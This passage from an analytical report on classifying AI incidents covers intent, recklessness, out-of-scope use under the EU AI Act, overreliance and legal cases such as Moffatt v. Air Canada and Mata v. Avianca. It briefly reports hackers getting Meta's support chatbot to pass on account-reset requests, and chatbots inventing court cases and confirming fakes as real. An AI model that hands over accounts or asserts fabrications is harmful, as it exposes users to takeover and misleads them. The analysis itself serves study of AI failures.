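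The attackers plainly meant harm, but accounts differ on what they exploited. SecurityWeek describes hackers who asked the chatbot for what they wanted, which suggests the AI complied too readily. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in separate code that should have verified that the person asking for a reset owned the account.

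Meta's engineers are best placed to know whether the AI worked, but the company also has a commercial reason to say it did. If Meta is right, the chatbot passed on a request that another part of the system should have refused, and the bug was an ordinary software fault. The system still failed at what people relied on it to do, which was to let account owners in and keep strangers out.

The incident was therefore both an attack and an unintended failure, and Hoffmann's scheme can record both. In a scheme that allows only one label per incident, the choice between "attack" and "failure" affects whether people next look at the hackers or at how Meta tested the system before releasing it.

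An outsider can also use a system to harm the people it serves without exploiting a bug. Trolls reportedly got TikTok's moderation software to remove videos by minority creators by coordinating complaints about the videos. Hoffmann classifies this as AI misuse because the trolls exploited the software's normal function. For TikTok, however, the case is more like Meta's than like a corrupt employee's, because both companies have to consider what outsiders can make their systems do.

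### Outsiders who use some other AI

Hoffmann cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing (deceiving people with false messages). Their targets included defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency organisations. The AIID dates the case to February 2024. Hoffmann does not name any organisation that lost money. As in the 2019 voice-clone fraud against a British energy firm, the attackers used an AI system, but the target may not have had one.

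When an organisation falls for such a message, its checks have failed, not its AI. Suppose an accounts clerk at the insurance company receives a fluent email, apparently from a supplier, asking for payment to a new bank account, and pays. The clerk would still have received the email, and could still have paid, if the insurer had never bought any AI. Retraining or switching off the insurer's customer-service chatbot would not prevent the next fraud. Requiring staff to confirm new bank details by ringing a number already on file might prevent it, and would work equally well against a forger who didn't use AI.

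By contrast, this attack would have failed if Meta had used a system that verified ownership properly for account recovery. The fault was in something Meta ran and could repair.

AI affects how good an organisation's checks need to be. Recognising a colleague's voice on the telephone used to be fair evidence of who was calling, but voice cloning has made it much weaker. An unchanged procedure that was reasonable ten years ago may therefore be inadequate now. If the checks fail, that does not mean that the clerk who took the call, or whoever wrote the procedure, was careless.

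OpenAI would classify the phishing as misuse of a system it provides and deploys, because the hackers were users of its product. The targets would classify it differently, perhaps as ordinary fraud. Anyone who adds up incident reports from several organisations would have to watch for the same crime appearing under both categories.

### Negligence and recklessness

In the cases so far, someone clearly wanted the harm. Lawyers also distinguish negligence, in which someone should have noticed a risk, from recklessness, in which someone noticed it and went ahead without good reason. Hoffmann's spectrum of intent includes both, but her categories fall into only two groups, which can hide important differences between cases. Suppose the insurance chatbot wrongly tells customers that their policies do not cover flood damage, and some of them give up valid claims.

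| What the insurer did beforehand | State of mind | Likely category under Hoffmann's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot built to talk customers out of valid claims | Intent | Harm by design |
| Saw in tests that it often misstated flood cover, and launched it anyway | Recklessness | AI failure |
| Never tested its answers about flood cover | Negligence | AI failure |
| Tested it thoroughly, and met an error that no reasonable test would have found | No fault | AI failure |

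The last three insurers need different advice. The careful one may need only to correct the error, and the negligent one needs to start testing. More testing would not help the reckless insurer, which already had the results and ignored them.

Intended harm is hard to distinguish from a side effect. Hoffmann classifies the marketplaces accused of rigging search results as harm by design, and Starbucks, whose scheduling software gave workers unpredictable hours, as integration harm. She thinks Starbucks probably did not intend to cause its workers hardship, but the marketplaces may not have wished their rivals harm either. In both cases, companies were trying to make money and other people were harmed.

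One way to defend the distinction is to ask whether the harm was the means to the gain. A marketplace that diverts a sale to its own brand profits because a rival loses that sale. On this view, Starbucks saved money by matching staffing to customer demand, and the hardship was a by-product. But the software did this by changing people's shifts at short notice, so the hardship was at least close to being the means. The MIT causal scheme's broader sense of "intentional" would cover Starbucks if its managers foresaw the disruption.

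### What the presumption of innocence does to the results

Hoffmann's presumption that borderline harm was unintended is fair to a named company, since an accusation of deliberate harm is serious. But it biases a count of incidents toward unintended harm, because every doubtful case is classified that way.

Suppose that, of 200 incidents, 60 are clearly intentional, 110 are clearly unintentional and 30 could be either. Hoffmann's presumption counts the unclear cases as unintentional, which makes the intentional share 30%. The opposite presumption would make it 45%. The true share lies somewhere between the two, but a reader who sees only the first figure cannot tell how much it depends on the presumption. Hoffmann does not report how many of her cases she classified this way.

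In 48 of the 200 AIID incidents she sampled at random, someone apparently meant harm, but she could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one built for the purpose. She is more open about this uncertainty than about doubts over intent, and shows the 48 separately instead of presuming either answer. She could also show the cases of doubtful intent separately, so that readers could choose their own presumption.

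The presumption also makes recent incidents look more innocent than older ones, because evidence of what a company knew tends to come out slowly, through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries. An analyst may label an incident unintentional in its first month, before emails disclosed in court suggest it was deliberate. Unless someone updates the label, the incident will still be counted as unintentional.

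### The case for a category of reckless deployment

Hoffmann suggests that later work could divide intent more finely. The obvious addition is reckless deployment, where an organisation knew its system was likely to cause serious harm and used it anyway without good reason. The New York transport authority's facial recognition programme, which reportedly went ahead after a trial with a 100% error rate, seems to fit. If the report is right, calling it a technical failure misses the main point, that somebody knew the trial result and continued anyway.

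The strongest argument against the category is that it depends on what people were thinking, which outsiders can rarely know. Almost any harm also looks foreseeable once it has happened. Coders could instead rely on records, and call a deployment reckless if the records show that someone warned of that particular harm, the warning reached a person with the power to act, and that person did not respond in proportion to the danger.

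Arkansas introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive. It cut many people's hours drastically, even though their needs had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated care for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Recipients complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

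The officials' conduct looks like negligence at worst in the beginning, but it came closer to recklessness as complaints mounted, so the right category may depend on the date. The complaints showed that people were losing care but did not show that the software was at fault, and officials might have believed that the old allocations had been too generous. Whether that belief excuses them depends on how thoroughly they investigated, and the lawsuit suggests that they did not do so very thoroughly.

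The British English-language test, in which voice recognition flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, is probably a case of negligence. Anyone who saw that total should have questioned whether the software was working. Hoffmann concludes that nobody assessed the results as a whole. If she is right, the people in charge lacked the warning that would have made it reckless to continue, though a simple tally would have provided it.

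Company filings can also contain warnings. In January 2026, before the Instagram attack, Meta told investors that its work on AI exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". (Prompt injection means feeding a model text that makes it disregard its instructions.) This is not good evidence of recklessness. Meta warned about the kind of weakness that the hackers reportedly used, but it did not mention the support tool or the harm, and if its explanation is correct, the cause was an ordinary bug. After the attack, Meta revised the passage in its next periodic filing but added nothing about this type of risk.

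To judge how much such warnings reveal, Allmendinger and colleagues sampled incidents whose type of risk the company had disclosed both before and after the event, and had two AI models compare each incident with the earlier filing. One model classified the filing as describing the harm for the same kind of system in 46 of 94 cases. In another 43, it identified only a general statement about the company's AI or a warning about a different system, and 36 of those cases concerned Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. The two models chose the same label 88% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.79), so coders can apparently judge fairly consistently how specific a warning was.

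Even a specific warning is not enough to show recklessness. Tesla told investors in February 2021 that it expected its vehicles to be involved in fatal accidents. Any large carmaker could truthfully say the same, and that alone does not make selling cars reckless. Someone has to judge whether the risk was justified, given the benefits and the available precautions, and finding more documents cannot replace that judgement.

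The label could also reward ignorance. A company that tests its chatbot and finds a problem creates evidence that could later show it was reckless, while one that never tests can only be called negligent, which sounds less serious. If the label carried consequences, lawyers might advise clients to test less or write less down. To prevent this, the category would have to include organisations that deliberately avoided looking for problems.

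For these reasons, the category of reckless deployment would be difficult to use in a public database built on news reports. An organisation reviewing its own failure can apply it more easily because it has the test results, the complaints and the messages in which someone approved the launch. If these records show that a manager saw the warning and went ahead, the organisation needs to change who can approve a system and who can stop it.

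## When is a system being used outside its intended scope?

Whether an AI system is being used outside its intended scope depends on how the use compares with the one the provider had in mind, not on whether the user means harm. For example, a recruiter might ask an office chatbot to rank 400 job applications, or a judge might consult a risk score designed for prison staff. The EU's AI Act has useful definitions for comparing actual and intended use.

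### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". This depends on what the provider says in its instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation, not on the deployer's plans. A hospital that buys a tool for scheduling nurses and uses it to choose patients for discharge is using it outside its intended purpose, even if managers planned the change carefully.

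Because sales material counts, a vendor cannot easily advertise a use and then rely on the small print to exclude it. Raji and colleagues describe a case where this would have mattered. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and had put its advice to go higher in manuals that users did not read. EU law did not govern those sales, but under its definition both the marketing and the manuals would be evidence of the intended purpose, so a police force that kept the default setting could fairly claim to have used the product as intended.

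Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not mention motive, so the recruiter with the chatbot could be misusing it in this sense while only trying to save an afternoon's work. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) criticises an older list of computer misuse techniques because "misuse" implies a deliberate act, which excludes accidental oversights. The Act's definition does include innocent conduct, though the word "misuse" still suggests blame.

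The definition does not exclude malice either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, bans providers from selling systems that can foreseeably produce fake intimate images of real people and lack reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them, and people who try this often intend harm. The Act uses "misuse" to define what a provider must anticipate. Out-of-scope use is a narrower category because it covers only departures from the intended use that are not meant to cause harm.

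### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants and safety components of some regulated products. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

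CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company does it anyway. The company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, sees a potential "massive time bomb" in these rules.

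The company would then need a process for managing risks, technical documentation, and an assessment showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Article 25 requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless that provider clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignored Microsoft's ban would therefore have to document a system it did not build, with no right under Article 25 to Microsoft's help.

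Many changes of purpose do not make a system high-risk or change anyone's duties. One example is the insurance company's marketing team using the customer-service chatbot to write birthday messages, which is outside the chatbot's intended purpose. The Act is less clear about an employee who changes the purpose against orders. It defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority", and an employer could argue that it had not authorised the use.

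Article 25 does not bind anyone yet. The definitions have applied since February 2025, but the European Union has postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date for uses such as recruitment has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that product-safety law makes high-risk. The amending regulation's explanatory recitals describe no changes to the two definitions or to the content of Article 25. A company that screens CVs with Copilot must already obey discrimination and data-protection law.

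### A test in four steps

The definitions suggest a test that an organisation can apply to any failure, inside the EU or out:

1. State the purpose in one clause, such as "answer customers' questions about their policies". A system that needs a paragraph probably has several purposes, and each needs its own comparison.
2. Find who stated the purpose, and where. A user's assumption about what the system is for is not enough.
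3. Compare the stated purpose with the use that led to the harm, looking at the task, the people affected and any conditions the provider set.
4. Judge the use, and not whether the system worked.

Whether a system is being used outside its scope depends on its intended purpose, not on how well it performs. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to ask about scope only after something has gone badly. A recruiter's chatbot might rank applicants perfectly and still be outside its scope if it wasn't intended for that task. Michigan used MIDAS to detect benefit fraud, which was its purpose, so that use was within scope even though the system made 20,000 false accusations.

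### COMPAS in the courtroom

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts have used its scores in sentencing and in setting bond, the money a defendant puts up to stay out of jail before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people. It found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk twice as often as black defendants. After a defendant won a shorter sentence on appeal, one judge admitted that the score had made the original sentence longer.

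Hoffmann classifies COMPAS as an AI failure. She argues that, "assuming use according to developers' instructions", such failures show either that methods of testing and managing AI systems are not good enough or that developers and deployers do not apply them properly. That assumption is doubtful when COMPAS is used in sentencing.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this question in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to prison, and Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The court noted that the software's makers had developed it to help the state's Department of Corrections decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. It still allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as the scores did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings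 about the scores' limitations.

If the court described the purpose correctly, COMPAS was meant to help corrections staff manage offenders, and judges who used it to decide the length of a sentence were using it out of scope. A court's permission can make such a use lawful, but the provider determines the intended purpose. The difference matters because a high score might lead a corrections department to offer someone treatment, but might lead a judge to lock the person up for longer. A sentence is also supposed to reflect how serious the crime was, which a prediction of future crime does not measure.

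The provider's position was less settled than the court's summary suggests. According to ProPublica, Tim Brennan, a founder of the company that made COMPAS, testified at another Wisconsin defendant's appeal hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing but had gradually become more open to its use in courts. If the company's sales material invited judges to use the scores, that would be evidence of the system's intended purpose under the EU's definition. COMPAS also included a separate score for pretrial risk, so a judge who used that score to set bond was probably within scope.

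The case needs both labels. Hoffmann's is still useful because unequal error rates are a problem wherever people use the scores, and the errors would have remained in bond and parole decisions even if judges had stopped using the scores to set sentences. Fixing the error rates alone would have left judges using a corrections tool for sentencing.

### NarxCare and the doctor who cannot disagree

NarxCare is a tool for American doctors and pharmacists that scores each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose, using a national database of prescriptions. Its maker says the score should inform decisions about care and not automate them. Many states legally require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe controlled drugs. In some states the police can see the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors and patients.

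Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear for their licences now rely heavily on the scores and prescribe less, even to patients with a legitimate need. Some people with chronic pain or several severe illnesses have struggled to get their medication and have been in more pain as a result.

NarxCare is meant to inform a prescriber's judgement about a patient's opioid risk. A doctor who checks the score before writing a prescription is using it for that task and on the right kind of patient. But the company's description also implies that the doctor must be free to disagree with the score. The threat of prosecution has weakened that freedom, so the use breaks this implied condition even though it fits the stated task.

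Lawmakers and police, not the doctors, caused this departure by changing what happens to a doctor who disagrees with the score. Hoffmann accurately classifies the case as a failure of human oversight, but a manager who read only that label might send the doctors for training. Training would do little for a doctor who already doubts the score and is afraid to say so.

This is arguably too lenient on the company. A provider can easily write that a score should "inform" decisions, and a company that sells a score where the law requires doctors to consult it can expect frightened doctors to defer to it. This looks like what the EU's AI Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to consider when they assess risks. The company's statement is evidence of what it intended, but it does not show that it did enough to make the intended use possible.

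### Tools that the employer never approved

It is tempting to treat all shadow AI, the tools that employees use without approval, as out-of-scope use. But approval comes from the employer and the intended purpose comes from the provider, so a use can break one limit without breaking the other. The insurance company might see all four combinations:

| | Within the provider's purpose | Outside the provider's purpose |
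|---|---|---|
| **Approved tool** | A call-centre worker drafts a reply with the company's assistant | A manager ranks job applicants with the same assistant, which its provider forbids |
| **Unapproved tool** | A claims handler summarises medical letters with a personal chatbot account | The handler asks the chatbot to diagnose the claimant, which its provider forbids |

A claims handler who uses a chatbot only for summaries may get excellent ones. The danger is that customers' medical details have gone to a company with which the insurer has no contract. Checking the chatbot's accuracy would not reveal this.

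Workers seem to break their employers' AI rules often. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by putting sensitive company information into free public tools. The answers are about two years old and cover any breach of policy, including breaches with approved tools, so they do not measure how many people use unapproved tools, let alone how many use a system beyond its provider's intended purpose.

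Public incident records provide little evidence about use outside a system's intended scope in organisations. Of the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded, 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, 23 improper use and 6 unanticipated use. Many of the 80 concerned students who cheated or publishers who replaced artists, not breaches of an employer's rules. Li and colleagues suspect that databases rarely record unsanctioned use by workers, even if it is common, because workers conceal it.

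### Models without a narrow purpose

The test depends on someone having stated a specific purpose for the system. But the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its "capability to serve a variety of purposes", and chatbot providers mostly set limits by listing what users may not do. A lawyer who asks such a chatbot for precedents is therefore not clearly using it outside its intended scope.

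If a company has built a narrower product on a general model, investigators can compare the use with that product's purpose instead. GPT-5 has no single purpose, but the insurer's chatbot is meant to answer questions about policies, so a customer who asks it which shares to buy has gone outside its purpose. If staff use a general chatbot directly, the employer can write a purpose for it, such as "draft letters that a claims handler will check". This is not an intended purpose in the Act's sense, because the employer is not the provider, but it gives investigators something to compare the use with. The employer needs to write it before anything goes wrong, because managers who write it afterwards are likely to exclude whatever caused the trouble.

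Conditions of use are harder to deal with. Chatbot providers commonly warn users to check the answers. If that warning counts as a condition, anyone who relies on a false answer without checking it is using the chatbot outside its intended scope, and the chatbot can hardly ever fail within that scope. A sensible rule would be to count a condition only if users can realistically meet it. A lawyer can look up six precedents, but an insurer cannot check every answer in 500 customer conversations a day without doing most of the work it bought the chatbot to avoid.

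A provider may also permit a use that its model cannot manage. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests that many apparent engineering, deployment and communication failures may happen because people deploy a model badly after misjudging what it can do. Even thorough testing can miss a model's weaknesses. The report notes that researchers had evaluated language models thoroughly on writing code, yet in real use the models could still introduce critical bugs that people overlooked. Models have since become much better at programming, but a provider's permission is still not evidence that a model can do a particular job.

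### Purposes that no system could serve

Sometimes a system is used exactly as intended, and the problem is its purpose. Suppose an employer buys software that claims to read job applicants' emotions from their faces, and follows the instructions exactly. Raji and colleagues cite Veale and Borgesius's objection that such tools rely on oversimplified categories of emotion and wrongly assume that these are universal across cultures. If the objection is right, the tool cannot do its job. Calling this out-of-scope use would wrongly suggest that the employer should have followed the instructions more closely.

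Emotion reading would then be what Raji and colleagues call conceptually impossible. Other tasks are impossible only in practice, because developers lack adequate data. In one project to support cancer treatment, IBM used made-up patients instead of real ones, and its system produced "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Developers with better records might have been able to do the same task. Whether a task is practically impossible therefore depends on who attempts it and when, so a judgment from 2022 may need revisiting.

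The argument that uneven policing distorts crime records may also apply to COMPAS. A score based on such records may predict arrest better than it predicts crime. If so, even corrections staff who used COMPAS as its makers intended would have had reason to doubt its scores.

Claims that a task is impossible can be hard to use in a dispute. Raji and colleagues admit that some of these claims rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, and that critics may also need to show a more ordinary failure. For example, a manager who doubts that faces reveal emotions can test whether the software scores the same applicant differently under different lighting.

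### Are most failures a misuse of computing?

*Not the Machine's Fault* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, takes the focus on use further and classifies AI failures as "computational (mis)use". The idea has some appeal because a computer carries out the operations people give it, and people decide which problems to give it, which data to supply and how much to trust the result. Judges who use a corrections tool in sentencing and employers who use software to look for emotions in faces are both using computation for something it is not suited to do. This might suggest that most failures result from human choices.

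But systems also fail at jobs that software can do well. Arkansas could have corrected the errors in its home-care algorithm and kept using a formula to allocate hours. Meta blamed the Instagram takeovers on a faulty ownership check, and software routinely does such checks reliably. If repairing the system without changing its use would have stopped the harm, the use was probably not the main problem.

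Other failures require both a bad output and a careless user. Li and colleagues point out that the AI-invented precedents lawyers filed in court would have done no harm without both. The provider could make such inventions less frequent, and the law firm could check its filings. Calling the whole event misuse would draw attention to the law firm and away from the provider.

Even clear misuse can be partly the designer's fault. The Las Vegas police reportedly used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, and other departments uploaded sketches and pictures of celebrities. Raji and colleagues argue that designers can prevent this with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. If the software had rejected bad photographs, the officers would have had to find better ones or stop searching.

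Missing error messages, bugs and bad datasets are also the result of human choices, so someone who holds the misuse view could count them as misuse too. But that makes the claim much less interesting. A collapsed bridge would then be a misuse of steel, and engineers would still want to know whether the design was wrong or the lorry was too heavy.

Saying that a machine made an error does not blame the machine either. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) sorts the errors of systems that learn from data by level of abstraction, which is roughly how detailed a description of the system is. A program can run exactly as its code specifies and still get the wrong result for the task its designers set. The misuse view is right about the emotion reader, which no repair would fix. But in Arkansas, applying that view would have left officials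 debating whether to use an algorithm at all while people with cerebral palsy waited for someone to correct their care hours.

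## When are a system's outputs or abilities overstated?

Three different failures come under the heading of overstated outputs and abilities. A seller can make a false claim about what a system does. The system can produce a confident falsehood, such as an invented court case with a plausible name and page number. And people can accept an output without enough checking, or pass it on as if they had checked it, which is overreliance. (The four-part business scheme uses "misrepresentation" only for people who pass on doubtful AI content.)

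Suppose a vendor tells the insurance company that its chatbot is 99% accurate, but has tested it only on questions about cars. The chatbot then wrongly states that a policy covers flood damage, and a call-centre worker repeats this to a customer without checking the policy. All three failures occur here, and a more honest sales pitch, a better model or a check of the policy might each have prevented the customer from being misinformed.

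### False claims about what a system can do

Raji and colleagues call false capability claims "communication failures", because they arise as information passes between the people who build, sell and use a system. Some of these claims start from a real test result. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans did. Outside researchers then compared it with expert translators, looking at whole documents, and found it less accurate. Microsoft's figures may have been right for the test it ran, but customers translate whole documents, so the announcement overstated what they would get.

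Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. It said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the model could effectively classify only academic writing, and independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled the case, and the final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The order also requires the company to notify customers and report on its compliance, but imposes no fine.

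Raji and colleagues explain that the FTC only has to show that a seller's claim is misleading and matters to buyers. It does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. This makes a false capability claim easier to establish than recklessness, because a regulator can compare the advertisement with the test results without knowing what the seller was thinking.

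Buyers of specialist products may be especially likely to become less cautious. Some legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, which should make invented cases rarer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Newer versions may well do better. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes these tools as more fallible than claimed.

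### Confident falsehoods and calibration

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next, using patterns from its training. Legal citations follow a strict format of two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model can learn this format without learning which cases exist, so it can produce a convincing citation to a case that no court ever decided.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' tests also encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would score 0.25 − (0.75 × 3) = −2 on average, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the chance of being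 right was above 75%.

Abstaining at the right moments requires some measure of confidence. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. In symbols, for every confidence level *p*:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

A system that reports 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. An insurer that sent out 1,000 of the system's answers without review would expect 50 errors and get 200.

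Calibration is different from accuracy. Engineers could make the system calibrated by adjusting it to report 80% confidence on those answers, but it would still get 200 of them wrong. The insurer would at least know that someone had to check them. A system can also be calibrated on average and badly overconfident on one topic. Suppose the chatbot reports 95% confidence on everything, and is right on 99% of questions about cars and 60% of questions about floods. If it gets nine car questions for every flood question, its overall accuracy is about 95%, which matches its reported confidence despite the errors on floods.

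Most users see fluent text without a confidence figure, and a guess may be worded as firmly as a well-established fact. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions but became less so after the training that turned it into an assistant. Even a displayed score can mislead. The 80% threshold on Amazon's facial recognition product set how close a match had to be before the software reported it, not the share of reported matches that were correct.

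Li and colleagues derived their category of hallucination from Raji's implementation failures, and not from the communication failures. This makes sense for deciding who should repair the fault, since rewriting an advertisement would not stop a model from inventing cases. (Errors that come from poor data or changed conditions need not involve any overstatement.)

### Why people accept the output

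Hoffmann describes two biases that contribute to overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the machine's answer when forming one's own. A claims handler with automation bias might accept the software's estimate of £2,000 for a damaged roof because a computer produced it. A handler who distrusts the software might still anchor on its estimate and settle on £2,300, when an independent assessment would have come to £6,000.

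A system's design can also make checking unrealistic. People are bad at watching a machine for long periods, as drivers must when a car partly drives itself. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which the driver-assistance system had handed back control less than a second before impact. Nobody can safely take over a car in that time, though a more sceptical driver might already have been watching the road.

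When someone passes on an AI system's output as checked, the next reader trusts that person and may not know that AI was involved. A clerk who would question a chatbot's answer might accept the same answer from the company's lawyer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the lower rate within a week, and spent months trying to get the money back.

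In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

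This was a confident falsehood without overreliance. Rivers considered Moffatt's trust in the chatbot reasonable, although a warier customer might have followed the link in its answer to the correct policy, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. A correct answer would have prevented the loss, since Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Nothing in the decision suggests a false capability claim.

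The Air Canada case may not involve a language model. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have displayed text that an employee had written. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attributes the error to the lack of a component that compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's policies. Such a component could have helped, but the tribunal's decision does not describe the system's parts. If an employee wrote the answer, Air Canada only needed to correct the text.

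### Walters v. OpenAI

A journalist used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the summary falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had no part in the case. According to *Walters v. OpenAI: When AI Hallucinations Meet Defamation Law*, a legal blog post, the journalist recognised the error, read the real complaint and did not publish the claim.

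Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the output. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), the judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist about inaccuracies. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as rejecting the idea that a company is automatically liable for every hallucination its model produces.

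ChatGPT confidently stated a falsehood, but there was no overreliance because the journalist checked it. The check prevented the much greater harm of a published accusation, though an accurate summary would have prevented the dispute altogether. The warnings may have prompted the check, or the journalist may have known the subject well.

A warning may not protect an organisation. Walters had to prove defamation under Georgia law, while Moffatt had a claim for negligent misrepresentation under Canadian law. Moffatt was also a customer asking a company about its own fares, and so had better reason to expect a correct answer than someone asking a general chatbot about a lawsuit.

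### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's legal database gave limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine". According to *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge's opinion on sanctions (Castel, 2023), Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue his point and then to provide supporting cases, and it made them up.

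One invented case, *Varghese*, named real judges, but its legal analysis was gibberish and its story switched from one plaintiff to another. Schwartz could not find the full decision when he searched for it, but he relied on it anyway. His testimony leaves some doubt about whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the first filing under penalty of perjury after checking its style but none of its cases.

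Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find the cases, but neither man withdrew them. When Judge Castel demanded copies, the two men sent in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". Castel jointly fined the two men and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to send letters to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

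It took both a confident falsehood from ChatGPT and overreliance by Schwartz for the fake cases to reach court. The opinion mentions no false claim by OpenAI about ChatGPT's legal abilities, and Schwartz seems to have misjudged them on his own.

Overreliance explains only part of what the lawyers did. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court, and thought the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. Bajaj argues that the review process gave no sign of whether a case was real. This is true of LoDuca's review, because good grammar does not show that a case exists, but Schwartz did get a sign when his search failed. A better checking tool might have given him the same sign sooner, but he would still have had to act on it.

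Many similar filings have followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about them, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses hallucinations that no judge noticed. Its total was 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

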